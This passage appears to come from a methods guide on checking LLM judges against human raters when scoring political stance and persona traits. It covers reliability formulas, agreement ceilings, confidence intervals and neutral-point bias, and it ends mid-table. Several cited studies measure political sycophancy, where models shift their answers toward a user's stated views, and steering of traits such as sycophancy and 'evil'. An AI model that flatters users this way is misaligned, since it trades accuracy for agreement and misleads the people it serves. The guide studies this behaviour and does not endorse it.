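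Correlations stay at 1 in the invented example only because the judge makes no random errors. With ordinary raters, correlations also fall when the texts are similar. Two raters who give every text a 9 or a 10 may agree closely and still have a correlation near zero. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a judge and 16 experts both gave nearly top marks for how actionable the advice was, but the correlation between them was not significant. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of scores.

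The effect can also make a judge's agreement with human raters look higher. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* chose its 300 texts for human rating partly by judge score, to include low, middle and high scores. This was a sensible way to cover the whole scale, but it made the texts more varied than a random sample, and the paper warns that its human–judge agreement should be read with this in mind. The problem is more severe when a judge is tested on pairs of very strong and very weak texts.

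For the study with 40 texts from prompt A, 40 from prompt B and 40 without a persona, agreement across all 120 will probably be high, because almost anyone can see that the last 40 aren't conservative. The relevant figure for choosing between A and B is agreement within the 80 persona texts, which may be much lower, as it was within each party for the tweets Le Mens and Gallego studied.

Agreement may also vary along the scale. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared judges' scores for 64 emotional-support conversations with the participants' own ratings. The overall correlation was .40, but the judges' scores were most informative in the upper half of the scale. The paper advises treating a ranking as inconclusive if both models score between 2 and 6. Each band of the scale contains few of the 64 conversations, so the exact boundaries may not be reliable. A scatter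 plot of one rater's scores against the other's is an easy way to look for such patterns.

### Averaging several raters

If raters make separate random errors, their average is more reliable than any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. With a single-rater reliability of *r*,

reliability of the mean of *k* raters = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A single-rater reliability of .40 becomes 1.2 / 1.8 = .67 with three raters and 2.4 / 3 = .80 with six, but reaching .90 takes 14 raters.

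Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs, which 13 people had rated for similarity. One person's ratings had a reliability of .590, and the average of all 13 had .950. They then collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed at .574, and the 13-rater averages at .940. The formula needed only two ratings per pair to predict well how reliability rises with the number of raters, so a small pilot can show how many raters the main study needs.

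They recommend reporting both figures. The single-rater figure shows how clear the task and instructions are, and the figure for the mean shows how far to trust the data the study uses. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings had ICCs of only .492 to .545, which would be discouraging if the study had used one rater, but the averaged ratings were acceptably reliable.

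The formula assumes that raters work independently. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalyses data in which three experts rated 1,600 summaries of news articles twice, and could see one another's first scores in the second round. Krippendorff's alpha was .41 in the first round and .71 in the second. The experts may have corrected real oversights, or they may have moved towards one another's scores. Either way, their second scores aren't independent, so the formula would overstate the reliability of the average. Discussion between raters belongs in training, before they score the study's texts.

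### Whether agreement between people limits a judge

A judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other, though researchers often say it can't. Morabito and colleagues argue that it can't when discussing the GPT-5 judge that graded their participants' work, but their results contradict this. For images, three human raters had an average correlation of .387 with one another, and the judge had a correlation of .575 with the average of the three.

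Nothing went wrong in that calculation. An average contains less random error than a single person's score, so it is an easier target to match. Suppose single raters correlate .77 with each other. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of three has a reliability of about .91. The ceiling for a judge is the square root of that:

highest expected correlation with the mean = √(reliability of the mean)

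A perfect judge, meaning one that gives each text the average score an unlimited number of similar raters would give, could therefore correlate about .95 with the three-person average. It would correlate about .88 (√.77) with a single rater, because only the rater's scores contain random error. The agreement of .77 between people is therefore not an upper limit in either case.

By the same reasoning, the ceiling for the image task was about .81, so a correlation of .575 left plenty of room for improvement. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making* reports a more extreme case, in which pairs of experts had an average correlation of only .158, ranging from −.24 to .88. Averaging the ratings of 16 experts raises the ceiling to about .87. Even a mediocre judge could therefore match the average far better than the experts matched each other, which the paper presents as a good sign.

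The mismatch makes judges look better than they are. Across three tasks, Morabito and colleagues found average correlations of .301 between the judge and the human mean and .298 between individual people, and concluded that the two were similar. To compare them fairly, we can estimate the judge's correlation with one person:

correlation with one rater = correlation with the mean × √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*)

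Here *r* is the average correlation between raters. For images, agreement between the judge and a person is roughly .44, against .39 between two people. On the other two tasks, the judge matched a person clearly less well than another person did. Its agreement with a person is about .12 for writing an outreach message and .11 for inventing funny acronyms, against .28 and .23 between two people.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, avoid the problem by leaving out one person at a time and comparing that person's scores with the median of the others, which gives people the same advantage as the model. When nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of computer code, Mistral Large agreed with their median at an alpha of .28, while the students agreed with one another at only .23. But a left-out student agreed with the median of the other eight at .40,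 higher than the model's .28. Across all three software tasks in the study, the best judges from earlier research scored below the left-out person overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better.

They also found that looking only at difficult texts can mislead. On descriptions of code whose accuracy and completeness had divided the three human raters, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median at .41 to .45, while agreement between the humans was near zero. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and picked the descriptions on which the other two people disagreed. The person outscored the other two by .39 to .48, a larger lead than GPT-4-turbo had on the same descriptions. When texts are selected because certain raters disagreed about them, those raters will necessarily have low agreement, and anyone else will look good by comparison.

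A left-out person is a fair standard for asking whether a judge could replace one rater, but not a ceiling on how well the judge can do. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound from the average correlation between single people and the panel's combined score, and explains that models may exceed it because it is only an estimate. A judge can also exceed it if its scores contain less random error than a single person's. In the example with raters who correlate .77, this method would put the bound at about .92 rather than .95.

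When some texts have more ratings than others, the ceiling takes a little more work. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, first calculates how much the texts' average scores vary. For each text, the variance of its ratings divided by the number of ratings gives the random error in its average. Then:

ceiling = √((variance of the averages − mean random error) / variance of the averages)

*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives an equivalent formula. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 texts with at least three ratings each, and tested the method by splitting the ratings in four datasets into halves. The square of the ceiling should match the correlation between the halves. It matched closely in three datasets (.798 against .801 in one) and was somewhat low in the fourth (.258 against .297).

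The ceiling depends on the texts as well as the raters. Cumlin applied the formula to a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Over all 2,500 recordings, the program's correlation with listeners was .873 and the ceiling was .954. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was .392 and the ceiling was .701. Listeners' ratings were less reliable for these recordings, which explains some of the drop, but the program also fell much further short of the ceiling.

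A high ceiling is not evidence that the panel measures the right property. Narayanan compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with the three experts and with five online workers who had rated the same summaries. The judge's average correlation was .55 with the experts and .04 with the workers. Both panels were reliable (.79 and .83, respectively), so their ceilings were about .89 and .91. The experts' ratings correlated with the workers' ratings no better than the judge's did. The workers' scores depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system had written it. A panel rating conservatism could likewise give consistently high scores to texts about gun rights and low scores to texts about libraries, whatever the persona prompt.

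### Confidence intervals for small validation sets

Researchers often check a judge against people on a few dozen texts, and the resulting agreement can be far from what a larger sample would give. A 95 percent confidence interval shows the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For a Pearson correlation of .60, the usual approximation gives these intervals:

| Texts | 95 percent interval |
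|---|---|
| 25 | .27 to .80 |
| 100 | .46 to .71 |
| 400 | .53 to .66 |

With 25 texts, the interval is so wide that the judge may be nearly useless or very good. Halving its width takes about four times as many texts. A significance test is a poor substitute for the interval because, as James explains, it shows only whether agreement differs from chance, and a correlation of .27 may well be significant.

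The bootstrap provides intervals for any of the statistics here. From a validation set of 60 texts, the researcher draws 60 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. All the scores for a text stay together. The researcher calculates the statistic for the new set, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of results. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives such an interval for each judge's kappa and draws no strong conclusions from small differences between judges. It also compares these kappas with those between pairs of human experts, so the mismatch that He and colleagues describe applies to this comparison too.

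If several texts share a topic, the researcher should draw whole topics instead of single texts. Narayanan did this with source articles, each of which had 16 summaries. A rater who considers any objection to the minimum wage conservative will score all the texts on that topic too high, and treating those texts as unrelated would make the interval too narrow. Drawing new sets of texts doesn't account for the choice of raters. With three human raters, the interval describes how far those three would agree with the judge on other texts, but three different people might agree with the judge more or less often.

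When average ratings are correlated, the sample size is the number of things compared, however many ratings went into each average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* collected 906 sets of human ratings, but its main comparisons are between 25 models. Human and judge averages correlated .63 for guardedness, with an interval from .18 to .84. For deference the correlation was .25, with an interval from −.21 to .59, which leaves open whether people and judges agree about it at all.

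### Agreement on averages and on single texts

Two raters can disagree about most individual texts and still agree about which model or prompt produces the stronger persona. Suppose their scores for single texts from many models correlate only .20. If each model wrote 40 texts and the raters' errors are independent from text to text, the Spearman–Brown formula applies with texts in place of raters. The correlation between the raters' average scores for each model is then 40 × .20 / (1 + 39 × .20), or about .91. The manifesto readers in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* benefited from the same effect.

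Averaging doesn't always help so much. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, human scores for single texts, most of which averaged two or more ratings, had a reliability of .25 for boldness and .43 for guardedness. For averages per model, based on about 37 ratings each, reliability rose to .50 and .62, but for verbosity it fell from .42 to .31. The raters could apparently tell a wordy reply from a short one, but the models may not have differed enough in average wordiness for 37 ratings to separate them.

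Nor does averaging remove a judge's bias towards hashtags, which favours whichever prompt produces more of them.

A researcher therefore has to check agreement at the level the claim is about, whether that is averages or single texts. Agreement on averages supports the claim that prompt B produces more conservative texts than prompt A. Using the judge to delete the ten weakest texts, or to show that a particular reply was out of character, requires good agreement on single texts.

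With only two prompts, a correlation between the raters' average scores shows only whether they favour the same prompt. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 if they do and −1 if they don't, even if the difference is a hundredth of a point. Each rater's average difference between the prompts, with a confidence interval, is more informative. If people score prompt B 0.4 points above prompt A and the judge scores it 2.1 points above, they agree that B is better but not on whether the improvement is large enough to matter.

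## How well ratings of ideology agree

In four studies from 2026, the correlation between judges' scores and people's scores for political text ranged from .63 to .92. Much of that variation comes from differences in which texts the raters saw, what they had to score, and how the researchers treated replies that took no side.

### Agreement on open answers

*Framing the Narrative* asked ten models about contentious topics such as abortion and gun control, and varied the wording to test whether it shifted their answers. One version of a question might say "undocumented migrants" and another "illegal immigrants", or a version might open with a claim that favoured one side. Three judges (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) rated each open answer on a five-point scale between the two sides of the issue, and the paper used the median rating.

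Three members of the research team then rated 200 of the answers, 20 from each topic, chosen regardless of how much the judges had agreed.

| Comparison | Correlation | Same score | Within one point | Same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' median with people's median | .85 | 64.0% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| One person with another | .77 | 54.5% | 90.6% | 75.9% |
| One judge with another | .79 | 64.8% | 91.8% | 78.7% |

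Two scores are on the "same side" if both are for, both against or both neutral. The 95 percent agreement within one point is the least informative figure, because a rater who gave every answer a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4. A one-point difference can also move an answer from neutral to one side, so two scores can nearly always be within a point of each other and still differ on the side a fifth of the time.

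A median has less random error than a single person's ratings. After correcting for this, the judges' median would correlate about .78 with one person, almost exactly as strongly as another person does, so the panel could replace one of the three people without much loss. The panel did no better than its best judge, Command A, which correlated .87 with the human median on its own, but the researchers couldn't have known beforehand which judge would do best.

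All 200 answers came from open-weight models, which limits the result more than the sample size does. Across the whole study, correlations between pairs of judges' scores were .70 to .79 for open-weight models but only .44 to .62 for three closed ones, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share of scores within one point of each other also fell, from 85–90 percent to 70–79 percent, so the lower correlations can't be explained by the closed models giving more similar answers. Perhaps the closed models hedged more. Nobody compared the judges' scores for these models with human ratings, so a researcher who rates text from such models can't assume a correlation of .85.

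### Why judges agree less about shifts than about positions

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* measured how far 13 models moved towards the user's politics. Each model commented on a short news item, first with no information about the user and then with a description of the user's political type, a statement of the user's opinion, or both. Three judges scored the replies from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The judges saw the news item and the reply, but not the description or the opinion.

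The judges agreed closely on the models' starting positions, with rank correlations of at least .91 between every pair of judges. They agreed less on how far the models moved. The correlations were at least .62 for the shift caused by the user's description alone and ranged from .38 to .76 for the shift caused by the description and opinion together.

Subtracting one score from another predictably causes some of this drop. Suppose one judge gives a reply −6 without the user's opinion and −3 with it, while another gives −5 and −4. The judges differ by only one point on each reply, but the first reports a shift of 3 points and the second a shift of 1.

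Subtraction removes whatever the two replies have in common, such as a topic on which the model always leans left. Judges find it easy to agree about differences of that kind, so removing them lowers the correlation. The errors in both scores remain. If the two scores are equally reliable and equally spread out, and their errors are unrelated, then:

reliability of the difference = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

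Here *r* is the reliability of each score and *c* is the correlation between the two scores across topics. With a reliability of .91, the difference has a reliability of .70 if *c* is .70, and only .40 if *c* is .85. (These values of *c* are invented, and the study reports rank correlations, so the formula illustrates the problem without reproducing the results.)

Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because both kinds of shift are measured from the same baseline and the judges agreed more on one than the other. Replies to a user whose description and opinion conflict may be harder to rate. For example, when a user from the group "Committed Conservatives" voiced a left-wing opinion, Kimi-K2.5's replies shifted 6.9 points to the right.

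Low agreement on shifts matters less if the researcher only needs the average. If a persona instruction moved every text exactly 3 points to the right, the measured shifts would differ only because of error, so two judges' shifts would have a correlation near 0 even though both averages would be close to 3. Averaging also reduces random error. If each score has a typical random error of 1 point, a single shift has an error of about 1.4 points, but the mean of 40 shifts has an error of only about .22. Low agreement is a problem when the researcher wants to say which texts moved, or to rank models that moved by similar amounts.

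For the human check, the researchers used 100 replies from the condition with both description and opinion, because the judges agreed least there. They didn't pick individual replies for being difficult. Three volunteers from their lab saw three examples, then rated each reply from −3 to +3. The average of their ratings correlated .63 with the judges' average. With 100 replies, the 95 percent interval is about .49 to .73, so chance is unlikely to explain why this correlation is lower than the .85 in *Framing the Narrative*. There is no figure for how well the volunteers agreed with one another, so it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from the judges.

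One reply that the study prints in full suggests where people and judges might differ. A conservative user complains about the cost of air-quality rules, and Llama 3.3 70B answers that the rules are "well-intentioned" but can hurt small businesses and families. It suggests a more balanced approach with support for the firms affected. The judges gave this reply an average of +8.5, in the band for replies that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values. The reply leans right, but another reader could reasonably give it a 4.

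### How much of a stance score comes from the persona

The same study gave five of the models a political persona of their own in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The three personas came from the left, centre and right of the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. The persona explained 24.9 percent of the variation in stance scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, about 21 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and 11.2 percent for o4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2. The user's description explained 4 to 15 percent, and the user's opinion explained 5 to 7 percent.

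All these factors and their combinations left 58 to 66 percent of the variation unexplained. The researchers attribute this remainder to differences between the news items, though some of it must be error in the scores. Two judges' scores could therefore correlate highly across all the texts largely because the judges agree on which news items drew right-wing replies. A researcher has to compare replies to the same item to find out whether the judges agree on the persona's effect.

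A persona also seems harder to recognise than a political side. For the statements of opinion, GPT-4.1 wrote some texts with no identity and others in the voice of a particular political type. Two volunteers checked ten of the texts without an identity and correctly identified the side in all of them. In a separate sample of 30 texts with a persona, they judged that 78.3 percent clearly reflected it. The difference may be partly because GPT-4.1 had to write left-wing and right-wing versions for every type, and a devout conservative who argues for the left may be hard to recognise. Still, a high correlation on a left–right scale is not enough to show that readers can recognise a particular kind of conservative.

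### Where neutral lies

Treating all text to the left of a stance score's midpoint as left-wing can be a mistake even when judges agree, as *PoliticsBench* shows. It put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over surveillance cameras, and had three judges score two properties separately.

The first score measured political values. Judges rated ten traits from 0 to 20, five associated with the left (such as egalitarianism) and five with the right (such as deference to authority). A weighted sum of these ratings gave a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The second score measured commitment, from 0 for a refusal or no stance to 5 for a strong stance with a commitment to act. Separate scores were useful because firmer replies could easily have looked like more extreme views on a single scale. Average commitment was 3.08 when the models answered direct questions and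 4.47 during the role-play, while their average political score changed by less than a point between the first and last stages of the role-play.

Pairs of judges agreed closely, with weighted kappas of .84 to .91. However, these figures seem to pool all ten traits, and the models' average scores ranged from 6.4 for deference to authority to 15.0 for "nuanced pragmatism". The kappas may therefore be high partly because judges agree that models are more pragmatic than deferential, even if they disagree about which of two replies is more egalitarian.

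The balanced control reply scored +15.5 instead of 0, while a left-wing control scored +50.1 and a right-wing control scored −62.3. The researchers chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because, in earlier tests, they had come out furthest right, furthest left and near the centre, respectively. Yet their scores varied less for the balanced reply (a standard deviation of 1.6) than for either partisan one (7.8 and 10.6).

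The scoring rule may explain much of the bias. It counts nuanced pragmatism, meaning a tendency to balance competing values, as a left-wing trait with a weight of +.875. It counts moral certainty as a right-wing trait with a weight of −1. Suppose a balanced text gets the midpoint of 10 for the other eight traits, 18 for nuanced pragmatism and 2 for moral certainty. After subtracting 10 from each score and applying the weights, the total is:

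(8 × .875) + (−8 × −1) = 7 + 8 = +15

A text can therefore score +15 just for being balanced, without favouring any left-wing policy. The rule also mixes intensity with direction, because a passionate text's certainty moves its score to the right, whichever side it favours. The trait scores here are invented, and the judges' actual scores for the balanced reply may have been quite different, but the weights would push any careful, undogmatic text to the left.

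The choice of neutral point changes what the study can conclude about Grok. Grok's average over the 20 scenarios was −7.8, which doesn't differ significantly from 0. But it is 23 points to the right of the balanced reply, or about 3.4 standard errors, which would be significant. The other seven models averaged between +24.8 and +38.6, which is still 9 to 23 points to the left of the balanced reply.

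The calibration used only three texts, however, which is too few to establish +15.5 as the true centre. The standard deviation of 1.6 measures how far three judges differed on one balanced reply, and another balanced reply might have scored 5 or 25. The right-wing reply was further from the balanced one than the left-wing reply was (78 points, compared with 35), but it may have been more extreme, so one text on each side is not enough to conclude that the judges treat the right more harshly. A researcher who needs a neutral point would do better to use ten or more balanced texts on the study's own topics, written by several people and models, and to report the spread of their scores.

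A detailed scoring rule can fix the midpoint in advance, but someone still has to decide where to put it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* asked six AI systems about Catalan independence, among other topics. Its rule gave 3 or 4 out of 10, on the side of Spanish unity, to a reply that the question must be settled within Spain's constitution, though such a reply may sound neutral. On abortion, the rule gave a 5 to a compromise that keeps abortion legal with meaningful limits. The human coder tended to place such answers slightly further towards legality, and the judges' scores were on average half a point lower than the coder's.

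Results that depend on crossing the midpoint are especially sensitive to the judge. *Framing the Narrative* counted how often a change in terminology moved an open answer from one side of neutral to the other. For open-weight models, the rate was 9.8 percent by the judges' median, but 7.8 percent by Command A alone and 20.5 percent by Llama 4 Scout alone. The choice of judge hardly affected the average distance that answers moved, as each judge's estimate differed from the panel's by only .09 points on average. A one-point disagreement between judges, such as a 2 instead of a 3, barely changes the average but can turn a neutral answer into an opposing one.

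An error in the midpoint seldom affects a comparison of two persona prompts, but it does affect any claim that a text is moderate, that a model leans left without a persona, or that a given share of texts are conservative.

### Replies that take no side

Some replies take no position, so they can't be scored for stance. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems. Most of the users revealed a view before asking a question and pressing twice for a direct answer. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified the answers and set refusals aside before scoring the rest for stance.

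The study counted an answer as a refusal if the system did not present a view as its own. "I can't take sides, but here are the arguments" was therefore a refusal, while "I think both sides have real merit" was a middle position. The judges gave the same classification to 93.9 percent of answers (a kappa of .885), and the study excluded the answers they classified differently from its analysis of stance.

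The choice of judge had its largest effect on the question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza, asked by users who had revealed nothing about themselves. DeepSeek's refusal rate was .90 when both judges had to agree but .18 when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. The two-judge rate excludes answers on which the judges disagreed. GPT-5.5 found 9 refusals in the 50 conversations, so for the two-judge rate to be .90, only about 10 answers can have remained, 9 of them refusals. The judges must therefore have disagreed on roughly 40 of the 50 answers, apparently over whether a joke about pizza expresses a view.

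Refusal rates differed between judges by at most .05 on abortion and .10 on Catalan independence, so political refusals seem much easier to identify than playful non-answers about pizza. But judges could easily disagree in a persona study too. A persona meant to be sarcastic or evasive may answer a question about the minimum wage with a joke, and a rule that drops disputed texts would then remove the texts most typical of that persona. A researcher who uses such a rule should report how many texts it removed from each condition.

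Giving refusals a middle score causes a different error. The audit measured how many points a system's answers on abortion moved for each step along a five-step scale from a strongly conservative user to a strongly liberal one. When DeepSeek took a position, its answers moved 1.53 points per step towards the user's side. Counting refusals as 5 out of 10 reduced that figure to .36 and reduced Claude's from .30 to .02. GPT-5.5 seldom refused, so its figure changed only from .79 to .70. DeepSeek looks moderate with refusals included, but when it did answer strongly conservative users, its answers averaged .1 out of 10, a position close to a total ban.

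People may also see a slight lean in text that judges set aside as a refusal. Before the main study, the audit's author scored 700 answers on abortion from an earlier GPT model by hand. The judges excluded 555 of these answers, nearly all as refusals. The author had given 347 of the excluded answers a 5, but the other 208 a 6 or 7, on the side of legality. The correlation of .74 between the judges and the author therefore comes from only the remaining 145 answers. It would probably be higher with more varied answers, because the earlier model never argued for restricting abortion and the author used only the upper half of the scale.

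Very short answers were also hard to rate because the judges saw each answer without the question. When users demanded a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most systems replied with a single word. On a scale where 10 is the strongest condemnation, one judge often gave "Yes" a 5 and the other a 0. Gemma's average for the final answer was 5.3, which made it look as if pressure had weakened its condemnation of Nazism. When the author scored these replies in context, the average was 10. Raters should see the question, though not the persona instruction.

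### Readers with different politics

Raters may place the same text differently because of their own politics. *PoliticsBench* cites a 2025 study by Westwood and colleagues that surveyed more than 10,000 Americans and found a significant left-leaning slant in nearly all of the 24 models tested. A survey of that size can show whether Democratic and Republican readers see the same slant or whether most of it comes from one party's ratings.

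A panel of three people can't reveal such a split. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, volunteers from a research lab at a university in Taiwan rated replies on the American left–right spectrum. In *Framing the Narrative*, the raters were members of the paper's research team. They may all have rated well, but high agreement among a few colleagues is weak evidence of how voters would read the same text.

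Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, used GPT-4o to score American news programmes from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Because they worried that GPT-4o and their research assistants might share a liberal bias, they repeated the analysis on a random sample of the data with Grok, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek models. These models differed in how far left or right they placed the programmes overall, but each agreed with the human coders about as well as GPT-4o had, and the study's main findings held with each. A judge's politics seem to affect where it places the midpoint more than how it orders texts from left to right. This may not hold for Democratic and Republican readers, since models trained on similar text may have more in common than voters do.

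### Which designs produce high agreement

The television study also has the highest correlation with human raters. Dutta and colleagues had three trained research assistants rate 250 transcript segments of about 800 words each, and GPT-4o's scores correlated .92 with their average. GPT-4o agreed with individual assistants (average weighted kappa of .87) almost as closely as the assistants agreed with one another (.88).

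| Study | Texts that people checked | How the researchers chose them | Judges' correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | 250 segments of television news | Evenly across the judge's range of scores | .92 with the mean of three |
| *Framing the Narrative* | 200 answers from open-weight models | Evenly across topics and types of question | .85 with the median of three |
| *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* | 145 answers on abortion from one model | From a pilot, after removing refusals | .74 with one coder |
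| *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* | 100 replies of up to 200 words | From the condition where judges agreed least | .63 with the mean of three |

*PoliticsBench* isn't in the table because its kappas compare judges only with one another.

These designs probably differ most in how varied their texts were. Dutta and colleagues divided GPT-4o's scores into ten bands and drew segments evenly from them, so their sample contained far more strongly partisan segments than ordinary television does. Only the most liberal band had too few segments to fill its share, because GPT-4o scored just 9 of 86,131 segments below 10. The wide spread of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach. The abortion answers varied far less, because they all came from a model that never took the restrictive side.

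Variety alone doesn't produce agreement, however. On the same 250 segments, an older method that scores text by its use of phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress correlated only .23 with the human coders. GPT-4o also followed cues that the coders recognised, scoring segments mainly by whether they supported, criticised or blamed each party. Inflammatory language made little difference once the researchers accounted for those features, and the same was true when they analysed the human ratings. Both kinds of rater therefore seem to have judged which side a television news segment took rather than how heated it was.

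News segments also give a rater more evidence than most model-written replies do. In 800 words, a presenter will usually name politicians and make clear whom they blame. A reply of under 200 words from a model trained to be even-handed may contain one sentence of sympathy for each side, so the score depends on which sentence the rater gives more weight.

Some of the gap between .85 and .74 also comes from a difference in the human benchmark, which was the median of three people's ratings in one study and a single coder's ratings in the other.

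Persona studies usually resemble the lower half of the table. If both prompts ask for a committed conservative, nearly all the texts will fall on one side of the scale, like the tweets from a single party in Le Mens and Gallego's study. A correlation of .6 to .75 with a small human panel is then more realistic than .9.

Pooling topics can also hide poor agreement on one of them. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the two judges' stance scores correlated .92 over 16,076 answers. The correlation was at least .88 on five of the six questions but only .40 on the sixth, gun control. The judges' scores on that question also differed by 1.4 points out of 10 on average, compared with .8 or less on every other question, so the low correlation wasn't merely a result of the answers being too similar. Gun control accounted for 507 of the 806 answers on which the judges were at least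 3 points apart.

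## How well ratings of character traits and social identities agree

People and judges can agree almost perfectly on whether a reply is in Chinese but hardly at all on whether it is deferential. Their agreement on a trait depends on how visible the trait is in the text, how strongly the model expressed it, and which texts the researchers chose for the comparison.

### The 0–100 trait score

*PERSONA*, Izawa and colleagues and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, all score traits in much the same way. They took the method from earlier research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy (flattering the user and agreeing at the expense of accuracy). It has four steps:

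1. The researchers describe the trait in a few sentences.
2. A language model uses the description to write a scoring rubric and questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
3. The model under study answers the questions while the researchers steer its activations towards or away from the trait.
4. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini in all three studies, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the score to find out how early in training a model forms these directions. To check the judge, they showed two people pairs of texts, one scored below 20 by the judge and the other above 70. Each person agreed with the judge on 91 percent of pairs (109 of 120 and 173 of 190). Across both people, agreement was 96 percent for impolite text, 95 percent for evil, 92 percent for sycophantic and 86 percent for humorous.

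The 91 percent agreement, like Izawa and colleagues' 92.8 percent, came from pairs that were far apart, so it doesn't show that a text rated 75 expresses the trait more strongly than a text rated 60. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of agreement on closer pairs. In that model, 91 percent agreement corresponds to a difference in strength of about 2.3. If the pairs were typically 60 points apart and equal gaps in rating reflect equal differences in strength, a 15-point gap corresponds to a difference of about .58, and people would agree with the judge on only 64 percent of pairs. The true figure could be higher or lower, because nobody tested pairs that close.

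The untested middle of the scale matters because the study's cutoff of 50 falls within it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count a text as expressing the trait if it scores at least 50, and calculate their persona vectors only from texts that score above 50. Some of their steered texts also fall in the gap. When asked how a refrigerator keeps things cold, a model steered towards humour wrote an exchange in which someone takes the word "freezer" for a joke. The exchange scored 39.6, and the human check doesn't show whether readers would find it funnier than a text that scored 25.

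Average scores have the same weakness. If steering raises the average from 10 to 50, half the texts may have risen to 90 while the rest stayed at 10, or every text may have moved to 50. The human check supports the first interpretation much better than the second, so a histogram of the scores is worth publishing beside the average.

A text can also score high on a trait because it talks about the trait. One continuation in the same study begins with someone considering how to manipulate people, then becomes incoherent and says "it is unclear whether he is evil or not". The judge gave it 81.6 for evil and 38.5 for coherence. The scoring instruction for conservatism has a rule about mentions that is meant for such cases.

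A better validation would use pairs from across the scale, with scores 10 to 20 points apart. It would need more pairs than a test of extremes, because agreement of 64 percent is harder to distinguish from guessing than agreement of 91 percent.

### When the validated scale isn't the one behind the results

*PERSONA* included texts from the middle of the scale. It used 200 generated replies, 20 for each of ten traits (the two ends of each Big Five dimension, such as outgoing and solitary). The 20 replies came from five questions, each answered at four steering strengths. Three experts with PhDs in AI or sociology rated the replies without knowing the steering strength. GPT-4.1-mini's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores each had an average correlation of .91 with the experts' mean rating.

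The experts and both judges used a scale from 1 to 5. The trait scores in the study come from three different set-ups, and the experts checked only one of them:

| Result | Questions | Scale | Judge | Checked by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait strength at each steering setting | Written for each trait | 0–100 | GPT-4.1-mini | No |
| Personality profile after combining traits | Scenarios adapted from a Big Five questionnaire | 1–5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Yes |
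| Comparison with fine-tuning and other methods | An outside benchmark | 1–5 | GPT-4o | No |

The last row gives the study's main result, which depends on a judge the experts never checked. Steering scored 9.60 and fine-tuning scored 9.61. Each score adds together the scores for opposite traits, so the maximum is 10.

The set-ups don't seem interchangeable, because the two traits rank differently in each. On the 0–100 scale, careless averages about 46 across the four steering strengths and self-interested about 11. In the expert validation, which used the same four strengths, self-interested replies scored higher, averaging 2.38 out of 5 compared with 2.22 for careless replies. The most likely reason is the change of questions, since a scenario about sharing credit at work may bring out more selfishness than a general question does. A correlation of .91 on one set of questions may therefore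 not hold on another.

Agreement between judge models gives some support to the 0–100 scores. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave average scores within 3.4 points of each other for every trait and steering strength, though they may still have disagreed about individual texts.

The design also makes a high correlation easier to reach, because each trait's 20 replies range from ones in which the researchers suppressed the trait to ones in which they strongly amplified it. The correlations for individual traits run from .88 (dependable) to .94 (outgoing), but these differences could easily be chance, since with 20 texts a correlation of .91 has a 95 percent interval of about .78 to .96. The validation also doesn't report how well the experts' ratings correlate with each other, so there is no ceiling to compare the .91 with.

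### Ratings of cultural identity, frustration and refusal

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, developed a way to strengthen or weaken a persona that is already in the prompt. To check their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, they had it and two people rate 120 replies, 30 for each of four personas, two of which were cultural identities. All three raters used the same criteria and a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (dominant), with descriptions at 0, .25, .5, .75 and 1.

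| Persona | Correlation between the two people | Average correlation of judge with people | Average gap between judge and people | Judge's average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
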